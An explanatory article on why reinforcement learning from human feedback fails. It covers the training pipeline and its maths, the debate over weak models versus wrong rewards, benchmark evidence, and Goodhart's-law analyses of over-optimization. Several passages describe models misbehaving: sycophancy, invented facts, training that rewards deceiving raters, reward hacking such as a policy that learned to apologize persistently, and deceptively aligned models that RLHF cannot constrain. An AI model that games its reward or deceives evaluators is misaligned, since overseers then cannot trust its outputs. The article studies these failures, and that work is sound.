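# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback fails: weak models or bad reward signals

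## How RLHF works and where errors can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate highly. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good result but most people can tell a better result from a worse one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used it on simulated agents. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one, and an algorithm turned those choices into a reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in the same way, with small changes. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had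 over 100 times as many parameters.

RLHF made language models far more useful, but models trained with it still fail. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists RLHF-trained models that stated falsehoods, told users what they wanted to hear (sycophancy), or complied with requests that their training should have led them to refuse. Researchers disagree about why. The capability explanation is that the models are too weak, or the feedback too scarce, to learn what raters want. The reward explanation is that the reward used in training favours the wrong response, and does so more as the model is optimized harder. The generalization explanation is that a capable model, correctly rewarded throughout training, can still learn a rule that goes wrong on new inputs. Any of these faults can produce the same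 bad answer, so this section starts with the training procedure.

### From a pretrained model to a set of comparisons

Suppose a user asks why summer is warmer than winter. Response A correctly explains in two plain sentences that the Earth's axis tilts, so in summer the user's half of the planet gets more direct sunlight and longer days. Response B is better written but wrong. Over several paragraphs, it explains that the Earth's orbit is an ellipse, which is true, and that summer comes when the planet is closest to the Sun, which is false because the closest approach falls in early January, during the northern winter.

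Training begins with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. It has absorbed both explanations from the web, and it may not answer the question at all. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a large pretrained model that was prompted for the US president in 2006. It gave the right name and then continued with text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are good responses written by people. For InstructGPT, these covered about 13,000 prompts. The result is the starting policy. "Policy" here means the language model viewed as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. We will assume that the starting policy writes A 70% of the time and B 30%, and ignore everything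 else it could write.

Next, the developers sample several responses to each prompt and ask raters which are better. These choices are the preference data. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses at a time for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Much of the method's appeal is that people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

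A comparison holds less information than it may appear to, though. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives on screen, and every response shown may be wrong. A simple choice also doesn't record how much better one response is. Casper and colleagues imagine one kind of response that is always worth 1 point to a rater, and another that is worth 10 points but whose value raters overlook 60% of the time. Raters will pick the 1-point kind in most comparisons between the two.

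### Turning comparisons into a score

The policy will need a score for every response it writes, far more than people could supply. So the developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

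P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, r(x, A) is the score of response A, and P(A ≻ B | x) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability that the rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, and to 88% if A scores 2 points higher.

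Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It minimizes the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where y⁺ is the response the rater preferred and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the differences matter, adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a score of 3 does not mean "good" in any absolute sense.

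Suppose that 60% of raters pick B, the wrong response, because they prefer its prose. The scores that best fit their choices put B ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly will therefore rank the wrong response above the right one.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while the reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training set 72.4% of the time and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time. These figures measure agreement and don't show how often the labelers were right.

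### Training the policy against the score

In the last step the policy itself changes. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response sampled from π, E[ ] is the average over such prompts and responses, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π₀ is the starting policy and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The score is the proxy reward: it stands in for quality, which nobody measures during training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over prompts and over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts weight on responses that were improbable under π₀. Researchers also use it to gauge optimization pressure, meaning how far training has moved the policy toward high proxy reward. The penalty has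 a practical purpose. Without it, Casper and colleagues note, language models often drift into nonsensical text that the reward model happens to score well.

The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make responses that scored better than expected more probable. People don't rate responses at this stage, and the 31,000 prompts InstructGPT used for it had no human labels.

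The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can derive the formula by writing the penalty as an average over the same responses as the reward, then dividing the objective by −β. The quantity to minimize is then, up to a constant, the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side, which is zero only when the two are the same.

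In the summer question, B starts at 30% and leads by 0.41 points in reward. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds in favour of B by 1.5, which raises its share to 39%. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises B's share to 96%, so a 60–40 split among raters becomes near-certainty. Real training only approximates this exact solution, but the direction is the same: the weaker the penalty, the more a small difference in reward determines what the policy writes. When the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, researchers call this over-optimization.

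Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to apply the same pressure. The developer samples n responses from the starting policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. If the reward model ranks B highest and the starting policy produces B 30% of the time, the best of four samples is B 76% of the time and the best of eight is B 94% of the time. Because best-of-n involves no training, the training algorithm cannot have caused a bad result, which makes the method useful in experiments.

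Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference data. It raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting policy as the baseline. It is designed to optimize the same penalized objective, so if most raters prefer B, DPO also pushes the policy toward B.

### Following an error along the chain

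Casper and colleagues grouped the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. They also marked each problem as tractable within RLHF or fundamental, meaning that only a different method could fully remove it. Their grouping is still a good way to trace how the policy might come to answer the summer question with B.

Errors may start with the rater. Some are random slips, which the 2017 work on simulated agents allowed for by assuming a constant chance of rater error, however obvious the better choice. If raters are right more often than not, these slips narrow the gap between A and B without reversing it, and more comparisons average them out. Collecting more comparisons does not correct a misconception that most raters share, and only measures it more precisely. The same is true of shared tastes. Lambert lists several that appear in preference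 data, including a liking for length, for certain formatting and for agreement with one's own beliefs. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

The instructions given to labelers can also bias the labels. When criteria conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers put helpfulness first in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In those cases, the reward was by design based on different priorities from the evaluation.

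The reward model can still go wrong even if every rater picks the correct response. Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a real comparison in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma", which was out of date. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a note about checking recent sources, and the rater rightly preferred it. But the better answer was also longer and more careful, so the rater's choice fits a reward model that rewards length and care as well as one that rewards correctness. A reward model trained on enough pairs like this may score B above A even if no example is mislabeled. Casper and colleagues class this problem as fundamental, since many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons. It gets worse as the policy changes, because its new responses look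 less like the ones raters compared. For InstructGPT, most of the compared responses came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

Even when the raters and the reward model both favour A, the policy may not learn to produce it. Training can reinforce only responses that the policy produces. If the starting policy writes A once in a thousand tries, best-of-16 sampling will find it less than 2% of the time, and PPO will rarely have an A to reward. Reinforcement learning is also unstable, and runs can settle on a mediocre policy.

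Alternatively, the policy may learn to answer the original question correctly but fail on a variant. Suppose a user writes that summer is of course when we are closest to the Sun and asks for help explaining this to a child, and the policy writes B. Every reward it received in training was correct, but if no training prompt contained a false premise, going along with the prompt received the same reward as giving the true explanation. Casper and colleagues put this failure under the policy heading, next to the failure to optimize. The two have little in common, however, because more training on the same prompts would help a policy that had not yet learned to write A, but not one that already writes A on all of them.

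A single appearance of B could come from any of these faults, so finding the cause requires checking what raters chose, how the reward model scored both responses, and how often the policy could write A at all. These measurements make it possible to split the total shortfall into parts.

### Three meanings of "too weak"

Lambert names three standard sources of error in this kind of training: a model that cannot represent the right answer, a model trained on too little data, and optimization that does not reach its target. People who call a model "too weak" for RLHF can mean something close to any of these.

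Wrong answers after RLHF may mean that the model lacks the necessary knowledge or skill. If it learned nothing usable about the tilt of the Earth's axis in pretraining, raters will never see the correct answer, so they cannot choose it. The remedy is a better pretrained model. The reward model can also lack knowledge or skill. Ouyang and colleagues trained their 175-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of only 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training a larger one could be unstable.

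People who blame weak models may mean that feedback is too scarce. The model could learn the distinction, but few comparisons involve it. In standard RLHF the policy never trains directly on the comparisons, so scarcity harms it through the reward model, which learns whatever separates preferred responses from rejected ones in a small sample. A shortage of feedback, which belongs to the capability explanation, therefore shows up as a wrong reward, and this blurs the line between the two explanations. One can tell this error from a lasting bias by checking whether it shrinks as more feedback comes in.

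Finally, they may mean that training stopped too early, when A scored higher but B was still common. Training further helps only if the reward favors A. If 60% of raters had picked A, weakening the penalty from β = 1 to β = 0.1 would have cut B's share from 22% to under 1%. With 60% picking B, the same change raised B's share from 39% to 96%.

### Human ratings among other signals

Few leading models now learn from human ratings alone. AI judges supply many of the comparisons. Lambert estimates that an AI comparison costs less than a cent and a human one costs a dollar or more. For open-ended tasks, developers also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. If a prompt asks for five obscure museum artifacts, one criterion might be that the response lists exactly five. In mathematics and programming, automated tests check the answer. The last training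 stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, combined such checks with reward models trained on preferences. Developers have not disclosed how they balance human and AI preferences in the newest models.

These signals fail in different ways. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but low in bias, while AI preferences are consistent but biased, for instance toward the judge's own writing style. Human bias is presumably low only by comparison, since Lambert also lists tastes that people share. Writing style doesn't affect the result of an automated test, but a program can pass an incomplete test without solving the problem.

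Much of the recent evidence on reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns high proxy reward without the quality the reward was meant to measure, comes from training with judges, rubrics and tests. These experiments are relevant to RLHF because they can show what a policy does with an imperfect score, whatever produced it, but they cannot show how often human raters would have preferred one response over another.

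## The case that models are too weak or see too little feedback

The AI safety company Conjecture argued in *AGI in sight* (2023) that RLHF had not worked well and that stronger optimization would make its failures worse. It cited models that were often unhelpful, untruthful and inconsistent. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 work on simulated agents, replied in the comments that these were poor examples. He attributed them mostly to "models failing to correctly predict which responses a human would rate highly". He said models fail at this because their capabilities are limited, and that the problem "is rapidly improving as models get smarter".

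In the summer question, this means raters would choose the correct explanation, response A, over the well-written wrong one, response B. The model writes B anyway because it cannot yet predict which one they would choose. Perhaps it has learned that people like long, fluent explanations but has not learned the astronomy. A stronger model trained on the same choices would learn that raters were picking the true answers.

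InstructGPT's reward models left room for this kind of improvement, even though they predicted held-out labelers' choices almost as well as labelers predicted one another's (69.6% against 72.6%). A model that always predicted the majority's choice could do better than a single labeler, who sometimes disagrees with the majority. If every labeler picks the majority's choice with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. Such a model would then match individual labelers 84% of the time. This assumes that disagreement is spread evenly over all pairs of responses. If it all comes from pairs that split labelers 50–50, the maximum falls to 73%. A better reward model could therefore have gained between about 3 and 14 percentage points.

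### Why models make things up

Christiano's brief reply does not explain why a model that can predict so much text would fail to learn something as simple as admitting ignorance. Just after ChatGPT came out, a participant in an online discussion of the release asked why OpenAI had not solved such a prominent and embarrassing problem after several years. Jacob Hilton had led OpenAI's WebGPT project, in which a version of GPT-3 answered questions by searching the web. He replied in December 2022 with an explanation that follows the stages of training.

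The habit begins in pretraining. Christiano, agreeing with Hilton in the same discussion, pointed out that learning to predict text gives the model no incentive to say "I don't know". If a date should come next in a text and the model can estimate it only roughly, the best prediction is still a date.

Demonstrations can then strengthen the habit. Suppose a labeler writes a model answer saying that the Earth comes closest to the Sun in early January, and the model has never learned this. Training on that answer doesn't reliably teach the model the fact, but it does teach the model to state dates it hasn't learned. Hilton noted that developers can partly avoid this by matching the demonstrations to what the model seems to have learned already.

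Reinforcement learning could undo the damage in theory, by penalizing false statements heavily and admissions of ignorance lightly, though Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that actual training and evaluation reward guessing. Hilton worried about efficiency. The aim is calibrated uncertainty, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and the signal for that is noisy. If a model claims 90% confidence on some kind of question but is right 80% of the time, one graded answer reveals almost nothing about the gap, because a correct answer fits either figure. After 64 graded answers, the measured accuracy still has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is only two standard errors. A simple rule, such as refusing a certain type of request, takes far fewer examples to learn because every example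 rewards the same behavior.

Christiano added that the comparisons in the original 2017 method preserve only the order of the responses. They leave out how much worse a false answer is than an admission of ignorance, which a model needs in order to decide whether to guess. He also suspected that the design of the models was partly to blame, since ChatGPT wrote whatever came up first. A model that could think before answering should more easily notice that it had made something up.

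The last cause on Hilton's list was that raters sometimes mark a false answer as correct, especially on complicated topics. Hilton called this "in some sense the most pernicious cause of failure", because more reinforcement learning does not fix it and training directly rewards the model for deceiving the rater. But Hilton suspected that it accounted for only a minority of the made-up answers at the time.

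Some errors would remain after any of these repairs. Even a perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 95% sure will be wrong up to 5% of the time, and a stricter threshold means saying "I'm not sure" more often. Hilton expected letting models look things up to help a lot. Hilton also predicted that making models resist "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) would be easier than stopping them from inventing facts, because sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from each piece of feedback, matters less for jailbreaks. The hard part would be generating strong enough attacks to train on.

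### A hundred times more feedback

When asked how much more data it would take, Hilton offered to "wildly speculate" that about 100 times more RLHF would be plenty for the models of the time to express calibrated uncertainty well. WebGPT used about 20,000 comparisons, while GPT-3 was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, or 15 million tokens per comparison. With 100 times more comparisons, there would still be 150,000 tokens for each one. These ratios understate the imbalance, because a choice between two responses conveys at most one bit of information about what the rater wants.

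WebGPT's contractors spent about ten minutes on each comparison, according to Hilton, so the whole set took about 3,300 hours. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would take about 330,000 hours, or roughly 170 people working full time for a year. Hilton thought companies could afford this, since most of the cost of RLHF was staff time and computing, although maintaining data quality at that scale would be a challenge. He expected developers to get much of the benefit with less data, for instance by teaching models to express doubt on hard mathematics problems or by automating parts of the evaluation.

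The amount needed might also fall as models grow. In an earlier essay on how much human data alignment would require in the long run, Hilton noted that larger pretrained models learn more from each example, and that a sufficiently capable model might need very little data to grasp what people want from it. The essay also gave reasons for doubt. A reward carries so little information that agents trained from scratch have needed tens or hundreds of millions of samples to play simple video games well. And in the scaling laws for models trained from scratch, the error takes roughly the form

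error ≈ c + a/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the size of the model, D is the number of training examples, and the other symbols are positive constants. Making the model larger shrinks a/N^α but leaves b/D^β where it was, so there is a limit to how far size can make up for missing data. Hilton cautioned that these laws don't carry over directly to pretrained models, but expected some such limit there too.

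### The argument and its predictions

Put together, the two accounts give this argument:

1. For most of today's failures, raters would prefer a better response if they saw it next to the bad one.
2. The model gives the bad response because it, or the reward model that scores it, predicts that preference poorly.
3. These predictions improve with larger models and more feedback.
4. So most of today's failures will shrink as models and datasets grow, even if developers keep rewarding the same things.

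This argument depends mostly on the claim that raters would prefer the better response. Christiano and Hilton had unusually good experience for judging this, but neither reported a measured proportion, so "mostly" and "a minority" are their estimates. The claim is easy to accept when a model fails to follow an instruction, since anyone can see the mistake, but much less obvious when the model confidently states a falsehood about a subject the rater does not know.

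The conclusion is also a little stronger than what Hilton wrote. For calibrated uncertainty, at least, Hilton proposed combining more feedback with a better reward. The hundredfold estimate depended on developers taking care to reward the model appropriately, which might mean changing the usual training setup. If comparisons lose the information about how bad a false answer is, a hundred times more of them may not be enough.

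If the argument is right, failures should become rarer as models get larger and are trained on more data, even if what is rewarded stays the same. The mistakes should also vary, because too little feedback should not favor flattery or any other particular fault.

Asking the same model the same question many times is a poor way to test whether scarce feedback caused its errors. A reward model fitted to a small sample contains chance errors, but these are fixed in its weights once training is over, and a policy trained against it may repeat the same mistake on every attempt. Scarce feedback can therefore produce failures that look systematic in the finished model. The chance element would show only if the developers collected a fresh batch of feedback and trained again, since the new model would then make mistakes in different places. Conversely, a model that gives a different answer each time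 may have learned the right preference but be bad at carrying it out.

### Where Christiano and Hilton stop

Neither of them thought RLHF would keep working as models improved. Christiano wrote in the reply under *AGI in sight* that RLHF was obviously inadequate for aligning really powerful models. One reason was that it cannot effectively constrain a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well in training for the sake of some other goal. Another was that human evaluators will eventually be unable to understand the consequences of the actions a model proposes. Christiano also thought it very plausible that language models would pose serious catastrophic risks. Christiano and Conjecture disagreed about whether the failures of 2023 were evidence of those dangers.

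Hilton's limit concerned the data. Developers should put quality ahead of quantity, Hilton argued, or in statistical terms should reduce bias before variance. Suppose a developer estimates how much better A is than B by averaging n ratings. The expected squared error of that estimate is

b² + s²/n

where b is the bias, the gap between what raters believe on average and the truth, and s is the spread of individual ratings around that average. More ratings shrink only s²/n. Say that bias makes up 20 units of the error today and variance 80. With a hundred times as many ratings, the variance falls to 0.8 units and the bias is still 20, so bias now makes up 96% of what is left. The figures are invented, but they show how Hilton could hold that rater mistakes caused a minority of the problem and still regard them as the more serious worry. The capability explanation can be correct about one generation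 of models and become false for a later one because developers acted on it.

Hilton wrote that a model with too little feedback falls back on imitating its pretraining text, which is relatively safe, whereas biased feedback teaches it to do the wrong thing systematically, such as deceiving the evaluator.

### How the forecasts have fared

Failures have become rarer as models have improved. The clearest recent evidence on consistency is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. From six answers to each question, the researchers estimated how often a model would get at least one of 16 attempts at a family right, and how often it would get all 16. The top five models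 scored 100% on the lenient measure and between 80.5% and 92.4% on the strict one. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 98.8% on the lenient measure and 18.6% on the strict one. So even the weakest model could do some version of nearly every task, and the stronger models' advantage was reliability. These scores understate everyday performance, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel got wrong.

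To the extent this test covers it, instruction following shows the same trend. Thirteen of the families ask for strict compliance with a format or a prohibition. Kelly and colleagues grouped them with arithmetic, sorting and similar tasks, and on that group the strict score was 98.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 30.0% for the small GPT-6 Luna. Small models also made 111 of the 132 errors in carrying out simple text procedures. In 42 of the 132, the response worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer, which raters' preferences seem unlikely to have taught a model to do.

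Developers changed their training methods between models, so comparing models of different sizes or dates cannot show whether failures shrink when the reward stays the same. Human ratings are also no longer the only signal, so the hundredfold estimate has not had a clean test either. A better test is to vary how long a single model reasons before it answers, because its weights and the rewards it was trained on stay the same. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on the strict measure at low reasoning effort and 67.6% at the highest. This fits Christiano's expectation that models would do better once they could think first. But the benefit varied by task. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort added 42 points on the mathematical and rule-based tasks and only 3 on vision.

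The prediction that failures would be scattered has held up less well. Failures do look scattered across the versions of a task. Among the top 12 models, most task families with any failure had exactly one version that caused trouble, and Kelly and colleagues infer that the models rarely lack the underlying ability. But failures on a given question repeat. Calculating from their figures for one and four attempts, when GPT-6.2 Astra gets a question wrong, the chance that three more attempts also fail is about 95%, compared with 52% to 71% for the other 17 models. At low reasoning effort, Astra's figure is only about 41%. More reasoning removed the intermittent errors but left almost all of the persistent ones.

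Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same version of a task. In task families where at least three models failed, the hardest version accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had landed on a version at random. Gaps in each company's own feedback would not produce that overlap. A biased reward is also an unlikely cause, because an AI judge traced 73% of the wrong answers to misread images, and raters have no reason to prefer answers that miscount objects. The models probably share a persistent, systematic weakness in vision, which is a capability failure.

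Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured scatter more directly. They put the same questions to each model at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. Hilton used these words differently, to describe the feedback. On multiple-choice questions and coding tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. In the Qwen3 family, which runs up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were more random than those of smaller models or about as random, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance and left the bias unchanged.

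These results fit the capability explanation, but the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believed that a badly specified reward played no meaningful part in them. They warn that where the training objective is wrong, the errors it causes would come to dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. *Humanity's First Exam* has the same limitation. Both studies concern mistakes that no rater would knowingly reward, so they provide little evidence about flattery or about falsehoods that raters find convincing.

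Reliability may also be improving more slowly than ability. Kelly and colleagues cite 2026 work by Rabanser and others in which AI agents' accuracy improved faster than their consistency from one run to the next.

The exam partly tests calibrated uncertainty, the behaviour that Hilton's estimate was about. The AI judge found expressions of doubt in 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. Only 4% of all wrong answers avoided committing to anything definite. The researchers did not label correct answers for doubt, so these figures do not show whether models hedge more when they are wrong. But the order of the companies does not follow the strength of their models. OpenAI's best models made the fewest mistakes, yet OpenAI's models overall were the least likely to express doubt when they were wrong. How readily a model admits uncertainty seems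 to depend more on how its developer trained it than on how capable it is.

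## The case that the reward signal is wrong

In 2023 Conjecture, unlike Christiano, expected the failures of RLHF to become more egregious as models grew more powerful, because stronger optimization would push the models toward increasingly extreme edge cases. On this view, the reward signal is at fault, and a model that optimizes it better does more damage.

In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI earlier that year, called the reward model "just a vibe check". He argued that it gives high scores to responses that raters tend to like, whether or not they solve the user's problem. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned from winning and losing games. Karpathy imagined training it with RLHF instead. People would compare pairs of board positions and pick the one they liked better, perhaps 100,000 times, and a reward model would learn to imitate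 their choices.

Karpathy saw two faults in this. People's impressions of a position might be misleading. Much worse, in his view, the optimizer would soon find positions unlike any that people had compared, which happened to get very high scores. A language model might start answering many prompts by repeating the word "the". Developers can add such responses to the reward model's training data, but further training produces others, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

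In the summer question, the misleading impression corresponds to 60% of raters picking response B, which is well written but wrong. The strange position would correspond to a response C that no rater saw.

### Choosing by score also selects for error

Both faults depend on what happens when a developer picks responses by an imperfect score. For any response, write

s = q + ε

where s is the proxy reward, q is the true quality and ε is the error. Suppose that across the responses the starting policy writes to some prompt, q and ε are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer samples 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

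The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winning response scores 3.55 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so each accounts for about 1.77 points of the winning score. The error averaged zero before the selection, but choosing the highest score favors responses with positive error.

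A developer who watches only the score will think the gain in quality is twice as large as it is, but quality does improve. A perfect judge choosing among the same 100 responses would have gained 2.51 points, so the flawed score captures 71% of the possible gain. With 10,000 samples, the winning response's average score rises to 5.45 and its average quality to 2.72. Larger errors don't reverse the gain. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, quality would make up only a tenth of the variance in scores, and best-of-100 would still improve quality by 0.79 points.

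Training with a KL penalty has the same effect. The exact solution multiplies each response's probability by e^(s/β), and in this example that raises average quality by 1/β and average score by 2/β. Weakening the penalty (lowering β) therefore raises both without limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version of this result, which assumes that quality and error are independent, that quality has no upper limit, and that very large values of either are extremely rare.

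Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that even in this favourable case, the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring responses falls toward zero as selection tightens. Average quality still rises, so they call this a benign version of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

An imperfect reward therefore does not by itself mean that true quality will fall as the score rises. Among responses with a given score, average quality and average error must add up to that score, so when the score rises by one point, their sum also rises by one point. In the normal example, each rises by half a point. Average true quality falls only where average error rises by more than one point for each one-point rise in score.

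### Rare but enormous errors

The error can meet this condition by having a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A very high score is then most likely due to a single huge error, whereas under a normal distribution huge errors are so rare that such a score usually requires some of both quality and error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out several cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. As a numerical example of one, suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance that the error exceeds x is (0.03/x)^2.5 for every x above 0.03. Most errors are tiny, and the correlation between score and quality across all responses is 0.99. The top 2% of responses by score have an average quality of about 0.95. The average is 0.64 in the top 1 in 15,000 and 0.52 in the top 1 in 1.8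 million, close to the 0.50 average for all responses. Every response in that last group scores at least 10, so its error must be at least 9 because quality cannot exceed 1. An error that large is nearly as likely on a bad response as on a good one.

The result depends on the tails of both the quality and error distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when quality is bounded and error is exponentially distributed, quality rises and then levels off as the developer becomes more selective. If quality has the heavier tail, greater selectivity makes the score a better guide to quality.

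A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this failure. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed error, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 15 points of average proxy reward for a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses gains the same 15 points for 0.0003 nats. If the error were instead normal with standard deviation 1, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

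The policy in this example is hardly better than the one it started from. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", though quality need not fall below its starting level for them to use the term. When a reader of an earlier version, Thomas and Kwa's *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), objected to the word "catastrophic", they replied that it echoed "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses a skill completely. They added that selection cannot push quality below its starting level when error is independent of quality.

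Real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points in average score. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed error but don't prove it. Still, if these models are typical, heavy tails are not the main reason RLHF goes wrong.

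### Errors that depend on the response

A theorem by Kwa and colleagues predicts that quality will keep rising when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but earlier experiments, described in a later section, measured a decline. Kwa and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that the errors are not independent of quality.

Independence was always a strong assumption. If a reward model overrates long answers, the error depends on length, and length can affect quality. A simple correlation between error and quality still doesn't produce a rise followed by a fall, though. When the two are jointly normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi calculate that each further point of proxy reward brings

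(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of quality, where a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is the one half found above. The ratio is the same at every score, so such a reward either helps throughout or, if c is below −a, does harm from the first step. To help at first and do harm later, the relation between error and quality must change as the score climbs.

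Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward is right on average at every level of quality, yet selecting for it improves quality only up to a limit. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores a response perfectly if its quality is below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre responses in between, it adds normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A score above 6 can come from a superb response, which is a one-in-a-billion event, or from a mediocre response with a lucky error, which is over a million times more likely. However hard the developer selects, average quality cannot exceed 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it works out at 1.) If the same error had applied to every response, average quality would have risen without limit, so making the reward model more accurate on the best responses made the outcome worse.

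Other kinds of dependence between error and quality can push quality below its starting level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has a thicker tail for worse responses. As selection for high reward becomes stricter, average quality falls without limit. These are existence proofs, and nobody has shown that real reward models have errors of quite this form. But they show that an unbiased reward with small errors can still be unsafe to optimize.

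Karpathy's strange positions are a more familiar case of the relation changing. A reward model learns from the responses that raters compared and extrapolates when it scores very different ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write that a higher proxy reward usually goes with better responses early in training, until optimization moves the policy into regions that the preference data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. Old data can create the same gap before training starts. Open preference datasets often contain responses from outdated models, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), which calls generalization to new prompts, responses and policies the central obstacle in reward modelling.

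*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Training against it made the policy apologize persistently. The proxy reward became inflated, and the run collapsed.

### From a small average error to a large loss

A reward model can do very well in testing and still cause this kind of trouble, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their statistical survey. Testing measures the average error on responses like those that raters compared. After optimization, what matters is how much worse the policy's favored responses are than the best available, and optimization favors responses that the reward model overrates.

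Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 responses from the starting policy have quality 0 and score 0. The remaining one is an apology without an answer, which has quality −1 but scores 5. Its error is 6 points, but the average error over all responses is only 0.006, and an apology would appear in about one test comparison in 500. Under the exact solution with β = 1, apologies rise from 0.1% of responses to 13%. With β = 0.5, they reach 96%, and average quality falls by nearly a full point despite the small average error.

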